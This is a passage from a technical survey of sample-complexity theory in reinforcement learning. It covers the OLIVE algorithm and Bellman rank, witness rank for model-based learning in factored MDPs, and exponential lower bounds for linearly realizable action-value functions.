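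OLIVE never eliminates Q*, because the column of Q* in every error matrix is zero and the estimates are accurate to within φ. So the function f that OLIVE picks always predicts at least about V*, the optimal value. If the errors of f have a small sum, its policy earns nearly what f predicts, so the policy is near-optimal. Otherwise, f has a sizeable error at some step on the contexts that its own policy reaches, and elimination at that step removes f. Jiang and colleagues chose the constants so that any policy OLIVE outputs is within ε of the best, and the error in the second case is at least ε/(2H).

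Without optimism, a valid function with a poor policy could pass the check. OLIVE would not reject it, and trying all such functions could take exponentially many episodes.

The following argument bounds the number of eliminations at a single step h, ignoring sampling noise for now. After an elimination with roll-in policy π, every surviving function g satisfies ⟨ν_h(π), ξ_h(g)⟩ = 0. Suppose a later iteration picks a survivor f with policy π′ and finds an error at step h, so that ⟨ν_h(π′), ξ_h(f)⟩ ≠ 0. If ν_h(π′) were a linear combination of the earlier roll-in vectors, this product would be zero, because f survived the earlier eliminations. So ν_h(π′) is linearly independent of them. An M-dimensional space contains at most M linearly independent vectors, so there are at most M eliminations at each step and MH in total, however large N is.

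The four contexts in the small tree give four independent roll-in vectors. Each elimination removes the wrong functions for only one context.

### Noise and shrinking volumes

Linear independence is too sensitive to small differences to use with real data. A vector counts as independent even if it differs from a combination of earlier ones by only a billionth, which no realistic sample would detect. The full proof therefore measures volume instead of counting dimensions.

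The vectors ξ_h(g) of the surviving functions are points in M-dimensional space. With noisy estimates, an elimination guarantees only that the survivors satisfy |⟨ν_h(π), ξ_h(g)⟩| ≤ 2φ, so their vectors lie in a slab between two parallel hyperplanes. The function that triggered the elimination had an error of at least ε/(2H) = 6√M·φ, so its vector was at least 3√M times as far from the middle of the slab as the slab's edges are.

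Consider the smallest ellipsoid around the region where the points can lie. Each such cut reduces its volume to at most 3/5 of what it was. The volume also can't shrink forever, because no cut ever touches a small ball around the origin. Comparing the starting volume with that of the ball gives at most

M · ln(ζ/(2φ)) / ln(5/3)

eliminations at each step. Jiang and colleagues adapted the geometry from a 1982 result by Todd, and they compare the argument to the ellipsoid method in linear programming. With M = 10, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 2√M, the bound is 184 eliminations per step, compared with 10 in the noiseless argument.

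The factor √M in the threshold φ comes from this geometry. If a slab through the centre of a ball has a half-width of 1/√M times the radius, the smallest ellipsoid containing the slice has the same volume as the ball. At a third of that width, the ellipsoid has about half the ball's volume. The estimates must therefore be √M times more accurate, which takes M times as many samples.

Jamieson gives a newer proof that uses a running matrix of the roll-in vectors. Each new vector multiplies the matrix's determinant by a factor that is large only if the vector points in a poorly explored direction. The determinant can grow only polynomially in the number of rounds, so within roughly MH rounds, up to logarithmic factors, there must be a round where the roll-in vectors at all H steps point in well-explored directions and the function picked has small errors at every step.

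### What the bound costs

With probability at least 1 − δ, OLIVE finds a policy within ε of the best after at most on the order of

M²H³K log(N/δ)/ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors in the other quantities. There are about MH iterations, and each elimination batch has about H²MK log(N/δ)/ε² episodes. The number of contexts doesn't appear.

The bound grows much more slowly with the size of the function class than with the Bellman rank M or the horizon H. For M = 10, H = 10, K = 4, δ = 0.05 and N = 10⁶ functions, log(N/δ) is 16.8. Squaring N raises it to 30.6, which multiplies the bound by about 1.8. Doubling M multiplies the bound by 4, and doubling H multiplies it by 8. Jiang and colleagues also give exact sample sizes, in which the logarithm contains H and M too. With those, squaring N multiplies the number of samples by only 1.5, and doubling M multiplies it by 4.4.

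The exact sample sizes also show how loose the guarantee is. The figures below use the same parameters with ε = 0.1 and ζ = 2√M.

| Stage | Episodes each time | Number of times |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the predicted starting values | 60,000 | 1 |
| Checking the chosen function | 42 million | up to 1,839 |
| Eliminating functions | 48 billion | up to 1,839 |

The total is about 90 trillion episodes. A similar calculation gives about 15 billion for playing random actions and reweighting whole episodes, so OLIVE's guarantee is much worse at H = 10. At H = 30 OLIVE's guarantee is better, at about 3 × 10¹⁵ episodes compared with 10²² for random play. These figures are worst-case guarantees, and nobody could run that many episodes, but they show which quantities the required number depends on.

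OLIVE's bound replaces the H⁶ in LSVEE's bound with H³, 1/ε³ with 1/ε² and K² with K, but adds a factor of M. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is about 4,000 times smaller for the parameters above. In a contextual bandit, where M = 1 and H = 1, OLIVE's bound reduces to K log N/ε², which is optimal.

The factor K comes from the random action in the elimination step. Jamieson distinguishes two versions of the average Bellman error by which policy chooses the action at step h. In the "V-type" version, which Jiang and colleagues used, the greedy policy of the candidate function chooses it. In the "Q-type" version, the roll-in policy chooses it, so the learner can test every candidate on ordinary episodes of that policy, and K drops out of the bound. However, the rank may change, and for a small MDP the Q-type rank can be as large as the number of states times K.

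Bounds from different papers should be compared with care because the papers scale rewards differently. *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL* (2022) adds a factor of H² to OLIVE's sample sizes because it lets the reward at each step, instead of the total, be as large as 1. Jamieson's Q-type bound of M²H⁶ log N/ε² uses the same scaling. Under that scaling, it has one more factor of H than OLIVE's bound and no factor of K.

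No algorithm can avoid a dependence on M. Jiang and colleagues prove that for small MDPs with M states per step, any learner needs on the order of MKH/ε² episodes in the worst case. Their environment contains about MH bandit problems, each with one slightly better action out of K. Each episode passes through a chain of neutral states and enters at most one of these bandits, at random. Since no bandit gives information about another, the learner needs about K/ε² samples in most of them.

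OLIVE's guarantee is larger than this lower bound by a factor of MH² log N, or about 14,000 for the parameters above. The original paper left open which bound is closer to the true sample complexity. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, proved the same guarantee for OLIVE under a more general condition. They also proved a sharper guarantee for a different algorithm, which requires Bellman completeness.

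### Relaxing the assumptions

OLIVE as described needs to know M, because M sets the threshold and the sample sizes. Jiang and colleagues remove this requirement by guessing M = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and running OLIVE with each guess until one run returns a policy. A guess that is too low can't cause a wrong answer. The threshold and the sample size still match each other, so OLIVE doesn't eliminate Q*, and any policy that passes the check is near-optimal. A low guess can only make OLIVE run for too long, so the procedure stops each run after the number of iterations that the guess allows. Guessing M doesn't change the order of the bound. A learner with Q* in its class therefore doesn't need to know the rank or verify in advance that it is low, though learning takes longer if the rank is high.

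OLIVE uses only the greedy policy of each f and the value f predicts for the greedy action. For infinite classes, the learner can therefore supply a class of policies and a separate class of value functions. Extensions of the VC dimension to each class then replace log N in the bound. The dependence on K becomes quadratic, which Jiang and colleagues suspect is an artefact of the proof.

The third extension covers the case where the assumptions hold only approximately. Suppose the best available function has average Bellman errors of up to θ instead of zero, and the factorisation into M-dimensional vectors is off by up to η. A modified algorithm then loses at most an extra

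8H√M (θ + η)

in value, on top of ε. The paper describes this as graceful degradation, but the multiplier is large. With M = 10 and H = 10 it is 253, so keeping the extra loss below 0.1 requires θ + η to be below 0.0004. More data doesn't reduce this loss.

None of these extensions addresses the problem of computation. OLIVE has to go through all N functions, which is infeasible for a class as rich as neural networks.

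### Low regret

OLIVE finds a good policy by the end, but it may earn low reward along the way because it runs policies that turn out to be poor and takes random actions. A simple way to limit this loss over T episodes is to run OLIVE for about T^(2/3) of them and then use the resulting policy for the rest. The losses from exploration and from the policy's remaining error are then both of order T^(2/3).

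Dong, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *√n-Regret for Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Function Approximation*, reduced this to order

√(M²KH⁴T log³N).

With a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The Adaptive Value-function Elimination (AVE) algorithm changes OLIVE in two ways. First, it estimates errors coarsely and refines the estimates only if needed, so it quickly drops a policy with a large error. Second, it replaces the random action at step h with a contextual-bandit method, which draws the action from a mixture of the surviving functions' greedy policies. AVE chooses the mixture so that every surviving function gets enough matching data and the mixture earns nearly as much as the current policy.

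At the last step this is an ordinary bandit problem. At earlier steps, an action also affects later rewards, which AVE can judge only by the surviving functions' predictions. It therefore checks those predictions by running the mixture. If they are wrong, it uses a binary search to find a function in the mixture with a large error at some later step, and eliminates functions there instead. Each such switch is to a later step, so the process must end.

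The analysis needs one more assumption than OLIVE's. For any two functions in F and any step, F must also contain the function that uses the first one's predictions up to that step and the second one's after it. Dong and colleagues call this very mild, because learners with a fixed horizon usually fit each step separately. However, closing a class of N functions in this way can enlarge it to as many as N^H functions, which multiplies its capacity, log N, by H.

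### Rank and capacity

Bellman rank depends on both the environment and the function class. The matrix has N rows, so its rank is at most N in any environment. If F contains only Q*, the matrix is a single zero and the rank is at most 1, even in the tree. Enlarging F adds rows and columns, which can raise the rank but never lower it. In an MDP, the rank is at most the number of states for any F, whereas the capacity of F has no such limit as F grows.

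A class of N functions therefore has Bellman rank at most N, but this bound is of little use because the learner can run every candidate's policy whenever N is small enough for the bound to matter. Bellman rank is useful when the class has a million or more functions and the rank is only ten or twenty, and a rank that low has to come from the environment.

Low Bellman rank isn't enough either if the function class has high capacity. When H = 1, every policy faces the same distribution of contexts, so all rows of the matrix are equal and the rank is at most 1. Suppose the contexts are images and F contains every possible function from images and actions to rewards. The rank is still at most 1, but observations on one image give the learner no information about any other, so it can't learn from a reasonable number of episodes. OLIVE's bound accounts for this failure through log N and for the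 tree's failure through M.

A problem with high Bellman rank isn't necessarily hard. In the version of the tree that pays 1/20 for every correct action, the error matrix at the last step only changes by having 1/20 in place of ε, so its rank is still 524,288 when H = 20. Yet 20 episodes are enough to find the path. OLIVE itself can also cause slow learning. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an environment where OLIVE has to try every wrong function in the class before it finds a good policy.

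## 2018 to 2019: model classes and witness rank

The tree that gives a reward of 1/20 for every correct action is easy to learn despite its high Bellman rank, but it is an artificial example. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) shows the same mismatch in factored MDPs, a well-studied class of environments. Even when the Bellman rank of a factored MDP is exponential in H, a learner can find a good policy in polynomially many episodes if it starts with candidate models of the environment instead of candidate value functions.

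A *model* specifies the distribution of the reward and the next context for every context and action. Given a model, the learner can compute the model's optimal action-value function and policy without running any episodes, which is called *planning*. A *model-based* learner receives a model class, which Sun and colleagues assume contains the true environment. A *model-free* learner receives only value functions or policies.

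It wasn't obvious whether model-based or model-free learners need fewer episodes. Each transition tests a model's prediction of the whole next context, whereas it tests a value function on a single number. However, a model also has to be right about details that don't affect the reward. Sun and colleagues note that earlier results showed almost no gap in small MDPs, while model-based methods scaled better with dimension in the linear quadratic regulator.

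### Factored MDPs

In a factored MDP, the state consists of d variables, each with a value from a small set O. The next value of a variable depends only on the step, the action and the current values of a few variables, called its *parents*.

Suppose a factory has twenty machines, each either working or broken, and the next condition of each machine depends on its own condition and one neighbour's. With ten steps and four possible actions, a table of transition probabilities between all 2^20 states would have about 44 trillion entries. The factored description needs only a small table for each machine, and its total number of parameters is

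L = Σ H·K·|O|^(1 + number of parents) = 20 × 10 × 4 × 2³ = 6,400,

where the sum runs over the variables. Learners usually get the list of parents and the reward function in advance and have to learn only these 6,400 probabilities. Kearns and Koller showed in 1999 that the number of samples needed is polynomial in L.

Q* may have no short description even when the environment does. One machine's breakdown can spread to its neighbours and eventually to all the others, so the value of an action may depend on the condition of all twenty machines. Sun and colleagues cite earlier results that Q* may not split into factors and that no polynomial-size circuit may be able to represent the optimal policy.

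### An exponential gap

The proof of the gap uses a factored MDP with two actions, + and −, and H = d + 2. Each model has a secret path of d actions. The d variables start at 0, and the i-th variable records the i-th action. The agent has no choice in the next transition, where every variable that agrees with the secret path keeps its value and every other variable changes to 2. The reward is 1 if the final state contains no 2, and 0 otherwise. Each variable's only parent is itself.

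For d = 3 and the secret path + − +, some possible episodes are:

| Actions | Final state | Reward | Final state in a scrambled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| + − + | + − + | 1 | + − + |
| + + + | + 2 + | 0 | 2 2 2 |
| + − − | + − 2 | 0 | 2 2 2 |
| − + − | 2 2 2 | 0 | 2 2 2 |

The 2s in the final state mark exactly the wrong actions, so a learner that knows the family can work out the whole path from that state after one episode.

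A model-free learner may not be able to read the key. Sun and colleagues define a *model-free algorithm* as one that sees a context only through its *profile*, the list of values that the functions in F assign to each action there. OLIVE, Q-learning and policy-gradient methods all fit this definition. Their theorem says that for any ε and δ between 0 and 1 there is a family of at most 2^H environments, all with the same reward function, such that:

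- With the family as its model class, a model-based algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best in any of these environments, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a number of trajectories polynomial in H, 1/ε and log(1/δ).
- Suppose F contains exactly the optimal value functions and optimal policies of these models. Then any model-free algorithm that uses o(2^H) trajectories (a number that grows more slowly than 2^H) fails on some environment in the family. With probability at least 1/3, it outputs a policy whose value is more than 1/2 below the optimum.

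Realizability holds in both cases, since F contains Q* and the optimal policy for every environment in the family.

The model-free learner fails because its profile discards the information that would identify the correct actions. At the last step, every Q-function in F equals the shared reward function, so a final state's profile is all ones if the state contains no 2 and all zeros otherwise. The states "+ 2 +" and "2 2 2" therefore have the same profile. At earlier steps, the profile shows only the actions taken so far, which the learner already knows.

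Sun and colleagues prove this by comparing the family with the scrambled version in the table's last column, where a single mistake changes every variable to 2. Profiles and rewards are the same in both versions, so a model-free algorithm must behave identically on them. But the scrambled version is a bandit with one good arm among 2^(H−2), which no algorithm can solve quickly.

For H = 20, the Bellman rank of this problem is 2^18 − 1 = 262,143. At the next-to-last step, a policy that follows a wrong path reaches a state where only that path's candidate predicts a reward of 1, and the actual reward is 0. So each wrong path gives the Bellman error matrix a row with a single nonzero entry, in a column of its own.

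### Witnessed model misfit

In general, a learner that uses a model class needs a way to check a model against data. If it almost never sees the same context twice, it can't compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, so Sun and colleagues compare averages. They choose a set of *test functions*, each of which turns a transition (context, action, reward and next context) into a number, and compare the average that a model predicts with the average in real episodes.

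Take two candidate models, A and B. The *witnessed model misfit* of B on data from A's policy is

Misfit(A, B, h) = max over test functions f of ( E_B[f] − E_real[f] ).

In both averages, the agent follows A's optimal policy in the real environment until step h, then takes the action that B's optimal policy recommends. The reward and next context come from B's predictions in the first average and from the real environment in the second. If B is the true model, the misfit is zero whatever A is. A wrong B can also have zero misfit if A's policy never reaches the contexts where B's predictions are wrong, so the learner may need another policy to detect the error.

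If the test function f is the reward plus B's optimal value at the next context, the difference between the averages is exactly the average Bellman error of B's value function with A's policy as the roll-in policy. Other test functions can detect errors that this one misses.

In the two-step environment from earlier sections, going right at the start leads to v with probability 3/4 and to u otherwise, for an average value of 0.65. Suppose model B predicts that going right always leads to a third context w, worth 0.65, but is correct about everything else. Its average Bellman error at the start is zero because the predicted value equals the true average. A test function that is 1 at w and 0 elsewhere averages 1 under B and 0 in the real environment, so the misfit is at least 1.

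Sun and colleagues require *Bellman domination*, which means that the misfit is at least as large as the average Bellman error for every pair of models. A simple way to ensure this is to include every model's reward-plus-value function among the test functions.

### The algorithm and witness rank

The algorithm follows OLIVE's cycle of optimistic choice, check and elimination, with models as the candidates. It stops when the average reward of the chosen model's optimal policy is within ε/2 of the model's prediction. Otherwise, it collects a batch of episodes at a step h where the model has a large average Bellman error, as OLIVE does. It departs from OLIVE by using the batch to estimate the misfit of every surviving model at step h and discarding those whose misfit exceeds a threshold φ.

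Bellman domination makes the chosen model's misfit at least as large as its average Bellman error, so the algorithm always discards that model and keeps the true one. The misfit test can also discard models that OLIVE would keep, such as the one that predicts w.

The number of rounds depends on how many different policies the learner needs in order to expose all the wrong models. For each step h, the misfits form a matrix with a row for each model A that supplies the policy and a column for each model B under test. A misfit is a maximum over test functions, and its matrix may have a high rank even when a simpler matrix would serve the proof. So Sun and colleagues allow any matrix Z with

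κ · Err(Q_B, π_A, h) ≤ Z(A, B) ≤ Misfit(A, B, h),

where Err is the average Bellman error, Q_B is B's optimal action-value function, π_A is A's optimal policy and κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The *witness rank* W is the lowest rank that such a matrix can have, at the step where this is largest. The lower limit makes Z large for a model that promises too much, and the upper limit ensures that the algorithm discards every model with a large Z. The learner never has to compute Z, which appears only in the analysis. OLIVE's argument about shrinking ellipsoids then limits the number of rounds to about HW, up to logarithmic factors.

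With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after at most on the order of

H³W²K log(N_mod · N_test/δ) / (κ²ε²)

episodes, up to further logarithmic factors, where N_mod is the number of models and N_test the number of test functions. When κ = 1, this is OLIVE's bound with W in place of M and the capacity of the models and test functions in place of log N. The algorithm can find suitable values of W and κ by repeated guessing, as OLIVE does for M.

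The test functions need not add much to the bound. For every three models and every step, the learner can compute in advance the test function that best separates two of the models on data from the third model's policy. Counting each with both signs, there are 2·N_mod³·H such functions, and they give the same misfits as the full set, even if the full set is infinite. With a million models and H = 10, the natural logarithm of their number is about 44, compared with 14 for the models alone.

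A model class doesn't remove the need for a structural condition. Sun and colleagues rebuild the 2016 tree with K^(H−1) models and as many test functions, satisfying both model realizability and Bellman domination, and any learner still needs on the order of K^(H−1)/ε² episodes. This is because the tree's next contexts, unlike the final state with its 2s, contain no information about which other paths are wrong.

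### Why factored MDPs have low witness rank

For factored MDPs, Sun and colleagues use test functions that are sums of one function per variable. Each of these functions depends only on its variable's parents, the action, the step and the variable's next value. They also change the misfit so that the action at step h is random, because B's optimal action may depend on every variable.

With these choices, the misfit is the sum of the errors in B's small tables, each weighted by how often A's policy produces the corresponding parent values and how often the random action comes up. It is therefore an inner product of two vectors. One lists the probabilities of the parent values under A's policy, and the other lists B's errors. The number of entries is

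Σ K·|O|^(number of parents),

which is 20 × 4 × 2² = 320 for the machines, although they have about a million joint states. For the secret-path family with H = 20, it is 18 × 2 × 4 = 144, compared with a Bellman rank of 262,143. So low Bellman rank isn't necessary for sample-efficient learning with a model class.

The random action has a cost. Bellman domination now holds only up to a factor of K, so κ = 1/K. The resulting bound is of order

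d²L³HK² log(1/δ)/ε²

trajectories, up to logarithmic factors, and it covers every factored MDP with the given parents. It is very loose. For the secret-path family with ε = 1/2, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it drops below 2^H only when H reaches about 75, although one episode is enough to read the answer key. The theorem proves an exponential gap for long horizons but doesn't give practical sample sizes.

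Later guarantees for factored MDPs are tighter. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024) gives a sample size almost proportional to the number of samples needed for the largest component, plus a bias term when the factorisation is only approximate. In one of its examples, the sample size grows as the tenth root of the number of state-action pairs.

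### What the separation depends on

Sun and colleagues caution that their theorem assumes model realizability, which is a stronger assumption than value realizability. A learner may have a good value class without having a model class that contains the true environment.

Even so, a model can be easier to represent than a value function. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs a broad class of MDPs whose models are simple constant-depth circuits, while representing the optimal policy or Q* is NP-complete. In these MDPs, a small value class is unlikely to contain Q*, even though a small model class can contain the true model.

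The other caveat is that a slightly richer value class escapes the lower bound. If the learner adds copies of the models with different rewards, such as a reward of 1 if the third variable isn't 2, their value functions reveal each variable of the final state. The profile then contains the answer key, and a constant number of episodes is enough. For H = 20, this makes the class 55 times larger and raises its capacity from 12.5 to 16.5. Neither capacity nor Bellman rank explains why the problem becomes easier, because both are larger for the richer class. In a small MDP with every possible Q-function in F, the profile always identifies the state, so the definition of "model-free" doesn't exclude any algorithm.

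Sun and colleagues defend their choice of F as the smallest class that contains the optimal value function and policy of every environment in the family. They leave open whether model-free algorithms could succeed under stronger assumptions about F. Bellman completeness isn't strong enough, because the F in their proof already satisfies it at each step. Backing up the function for a given path gives that path's function one step earlier, and backing up the final reward gives the function for the true path.

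The meaning of "model-free" is also open to dispute. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an algorithm as model-free if it uses much less memory than storing the full model would take. An algorithm that looks directly at the final state but stores very little would then be model-free, and the lower bound wouldn't apply to it.

Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2023), in *Efficiency Separation between RL Methods*, object that the model-based algorithm has to know the family of problems in advance, and they prove a similar gap with a method that doesn't. Their environments have one side where the agent has no control but often reaches the rewarding final state by chance, and another side where exactly one sequence of actions leads to that state. The successful method takes random actions, picks a rewarding final state as its goal, and learns to predict which action leads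 from a given state to a given final state. It needs only polynomially many samples.

The lower bound of Pinon and colleagues applies to methods that use the next state only through functions that treat all its coordinates alike. These methods, which include some model-based ones such as planning with tree search, need on the order of 2^H calls to the environment. In experiments with neural networks, the goal-based method used 1,000 trajectories and kept working at much longer horizons than two model-free methods that used 50,000 each. These results suggest that the important difference is whether a learner uses the detailed information in the next state, which a model makes possible but doesn't guarantee.

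### Is witness rank ever larger than Bellman rank?

Witness rank is never larger than Bellman rank, as Sun and colleagues state. This follows from the definition of witness rank as the lowest rank among the allowed matrices Z. With κ = 1, the matrix of average Bellman errors is an allowed choice of Z, because Bellman domination keeps it below the misfit. This contradicts Steier, who calls the two ranks "incomparable in general" without giving a proof.

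This argument requires that the test functions satisfy Bellman domination and that the Bellman rank be that of the value functions induced by the same model class. A learner with only a value class has no witness rank to compare. In the factored version with random actions, the inequality between the ranks still holds, but with κ = 1/K, which adds a factor of K² to the sample bound. *Bilinear Classes*, whose authors include Sun, likewise lists witness rank as the more general framework.

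Either algorithm can have the better guarantee on the number of episodes. Sun and colleagues describe these guarantees, not the ranks, as "in general incomparable", because a model class is at least as large as the value class it induces and can be far larger. Suppose that only one of the twenty machines affects the reward and that a million value functions are enough. A model class that specifies all 6,400 transition probabilities to the nearest hundredth has a capacity of about 29,000, compared with 14 for the value class. If the ranks were equal, the model-based bound would be about 2,000 times larger. The model-based algorithm has the better guarantee when the environment is about as easy to describe as Q*, or when the witness rank is low enough to make up for the extra capacity.

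The original witness rank is V-type, like the original Bellman rank. *GEC* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) also defines a Q-type version, which removes the factor K from the paper's complexity measure.

Low witness rank isn't necessary for sample-efficient learning either. According to *Bilinear Classes*, both Bellman rank and witness rank can be high when the value functions are linear in known features and the class is Bellman-complete, even though a sample-efficient algorithm exists for that case.

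## 2019 to 2023: whether a linear function class is enough

Linear functions are the easy case in supervised learning. If the target is the inner product ⟨w, φ(x, a)⟩, where φ(x, a) is a known vector of d numerical features of the context and action and w is an unknown weight vector, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to d, however many inputs there are. The matching assumption in reinforcement learning is that Q* is linear in d known features. F is then the class of linear functions of those features, its capacity is about d, and realizability holds. Windows on Theory's *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a set of lecture notes, compares this problem to linear regression and gives an exponential lower bound as the reason nobody had solved it.

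At H = 1 the assumption is enough, and the bound does not depend on the number of actions K. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) explain in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that the learner samples roughly d well-chosen pairs of context and action, fits w by least squares and predicts the value of every other pair. The problem with one good arm among K is not a counterexample, because its K candidate functions are linearly independent and an exact linear representation needs K features. The 2016 tree needs exponentially many features for the same reason, so it does not settle the case where H is large and d is small.

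### Nearly perpendicular vectors

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are almost perpendicular. A consequence of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is that whenever d is at least 8 ln(n)/γ², there are n unit vectors whose pairwise inner products all lie between −γ and γ. With γ = 0.1, a million such vectors fit into 11,053 dimensions, and 10^30 fit into 55,263. Randomly drawn unit vectors have this property with reasonable probability.

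Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, used these vectors as features for a tree with two actions, no noise, and a single leaf with reward 1. Each branch of the tree (a context together with an action) gets its own vector. At every level, exactly one branch leads towards the rewarded leaf, and the weight vector for that level is that branch's vector. The linear prediction is then 1 for that branch and within γ of 0 for all others, so it is within γ of Q* everywhere. The features are the same wherever the rewarded leaf is, so they don't help the learner find it, and the learner has to search the leaves as before.

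Let α be the largest error of the best linear fit. Du and colleagues prove that an algorithm that comes within 1/2 of the best value with probability 0.9 needs on the order of

min{2^H, exp(dα²/16)}

episodes in such a tree. With 100 steps and a million features, an error of 0.034 is enough to make this 2^100, or about 10^30. The bound survives two concessions to the learner. It may know all the transitions in advance, so that only the reward is unknown. And the features may fit the action-value function of every policy, not only Q*, to within α. (A fixed policy earns something on at most one branch per level, so the same choice of weights works.)

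A linear policy class does even worse. In this tree, a single feature, +1 for left and −1 for right, can represent an optimal policy exactly. The sign of one weight per level gives the correct move on the path, and moves off the path don't matter. Du and colleagues also build a version in which the best action beats the others by a clear margin in every context. Such a margin makes supervised classification much easier, but the learner here still needs on the order of min{2^H, 2^d} episodes.

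### How much accuracy to ask for

Two replies appeared within weeks. Both reduce the problem to a single step with K actions, no noise, and rewards that are linear to within α, and both ask how close to the best action the learner has to get. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, give the cleanest pair of statements:

- For any ε above α, there are features and a large enough K such that finding an action within ε of the best takes at least ½·exp((d − 1)(α/ε)²/8) queries.
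- If ε is larger than 2α(1 + √(2d)), then about 4d·log log d + 16 queries are enough, for any features and any K.

With 1,000 features and an approximation error of α = 0.001, a learner may need 18 trillion queries to reach a target error of ε = 0.002, but it needs fewer than 7,800 to reach ε = 0.092. The threshold between these two regimes is roughly α√d, where d is the number of features.

The method that needs few queries relies on Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem on experimental design. The theorem guarantees a small weighted set of actions from which least squares can extrapolate in every direction with limited error. The learner queries those actions and fits w. Each answer may be off by up to α from the linear trend, and the prediction for any other action combines these errors with coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most √(2d). Every prediction is therefore within α(1 +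 √(2d)) of the true value, so choosing the action with the highest prediction loses at most 2α(1 + √(2d)).

The √d doesn't appear in supervised learning. With n examples, the average squared error is of order d/n + α², because the examples and the test inputs come from the same distribution. But a learner that picks the action with the highest predicted value can be misled by its single worst prediction, even if its average error is small.

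*Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) reaches a similar threshold through the eluder dimension, a measure of function classes covered in the next section, and interprets it. The hard features exist only when α√d is at least √(8 ln K), which is 10.5 for a million actions. One can generate such features without knowing anything about the rewards, so an error of that size does not show that the features are informative. When α√d is small (at most 1/100 for ε = 1/4), features can fit the rewards that well only if they carry information about them, which the learner can use.

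Du and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same fact. They argued that their bound isn't pathological because almost any feature extractor makes the tree hard, and that the last layer of a modern network is so wide that the condition on α holds even for small errors. I think the replies read the theorem better, because "almost any extractor" means a random one, which nobody would call a good representation. But the warning about wide layers still holds, since a practitioner who knows only that a million features fit the values to within 0.034 can't tell an informative representation from a useless one.

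For longer horizons, Lattimore and colleagues give a guarantee for learning with a generative model when the action-value function of every policy is linear to within α. The learner picks its small set of state-action pairs once. It then repeatedly estimates the current policy's values at those pairs by simulation, fits a linear function to them and switches to that function's greedy policy. The final policy loses at most a constant times α√d times the square of the effective horizon. Up to logarithms, the number of samples is proportional to d/α² times the fourth power of the effective horizon. Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions.

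### When Q* is exactly linear

When α = 0, the √d factor has no effect, and Du and colleagues listed this case as an open problem. Wen and Van Roy had already given a partial answer in 2013. They showed that in deterministic environments a learner can limit suboptimal play to at most d episodes, because each episode either goes as predicted or rules out one dimension of the possible weights.

Noise in the rewards breaks this argument. The natural method is then fitted Q-iteration run backwards from the last step, but its errors compound. The learner fits the last step's expected rewards, which are exactly linear, with some small error. That error makes the labels one step earlier slightly nonlinear, and fitting them magnifies it by about √(2d), as in the misspecified bandit. The same happens at each earlier step. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári bound the number of queries the method needs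 at about H⁵(2d)^(H+1)/ε². For d = 50 and H = 10, the factor (2d)^(H+1) alone is 10^22.

They also prove that some such exponential growth is unavoidable. Even with a generative model and exactly linear Q*, a learner needs at least on the order of min(e^(cd), 2^H) queries, for some constant c. Their environment has a number of actions exponential in d, and the actions' vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. One secret action a* is best in every context.

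1. Playing a* pays a reward at once, and nothing after it pays anything.
2. Playing another action pays nothing and leads one step deeper, where a* is still available for a smaller reward. Repeating an earlier action forfeits the rest of the episode.
3. At the last step, actions other than a* pay 1 with a probability of at most τ, and otherwise 0.

With γ = 0.1 and H = 20, the reward for a* is about 0.39 at the first step and less than 2 × 10⁻¹³ at the last, and τ is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The weight vector is a constant entry followed by the vector of a*, scaled down by τ. An action's value therefore depends on the inner product of its vector with that of a*, which is 1 for a* and at most 0.1 for the rest. The features also contain a factor that shrinks 4.5-fold with each step. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári tune the features so that the value of each wrong action equals the value of playing a*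 one step later, as the Bellman equation requires. They do this for every action as though it were a*, so the features don't reveal which action is a*.

About d measurements of first-step values would be enough to solve for w, but the learner can't take them, because querying a wrong action returns only a reward of 0 and a next context. The action's value would show up only if the learner went on to play a*, which is what it is trying to find. A reward directly samples a wrong action's value only at the last step, where the values are almost zero. Even with a simulator that lets it jump to the last step, the learner must either make about 1/τ tries to get a single informative reward or hit a* by luck.

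The proof compares this environment with one in which every reward is 0 and no action is special. As long as the learner hasn't tried a*, any history of n queries possible in the second environment is at least (1 − τ)^n times as likely in the first, so the learner behaves almost identically in both. With 55,264 features, 10^30 actions and H = 20, the proof's explicit constants imply that finding a policy within 0.07 of the best takes at least 2.8 trillion queries. Linear regression needs a number of examples proportional to the number of features.

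### A gap between the best and second-best action

The construction depends on the best action being better by a vanishing amount at the last step. Assuming a *suboptimality gap* rules this out, because the best action in every context must then beat any worse one by at least a constant. With a generative model, this assumption makes sample-efficient learning possible. Once the learner's estimates at the last step are accurate to within less than half the gap, its greedy action there is exactly optimal. It can then simulate optimal play from the step before and collect unbiased labels, so the errors stop multiplying.

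Without a simulator, a constant suboptimality gap isn't enough for sample-efficient learning. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* describes a "leaking complete graph" in which the gap is 1/24 and an online learner still needs a number of episodes exponential in min(d, H) to get within 0.05 of the best value. There are e^(d/288) actions, one context for each action, and a terminal context. Taking action b leads to context b with probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise to the terminal context. The secret action instead gives a reward immediately and ends the episode.

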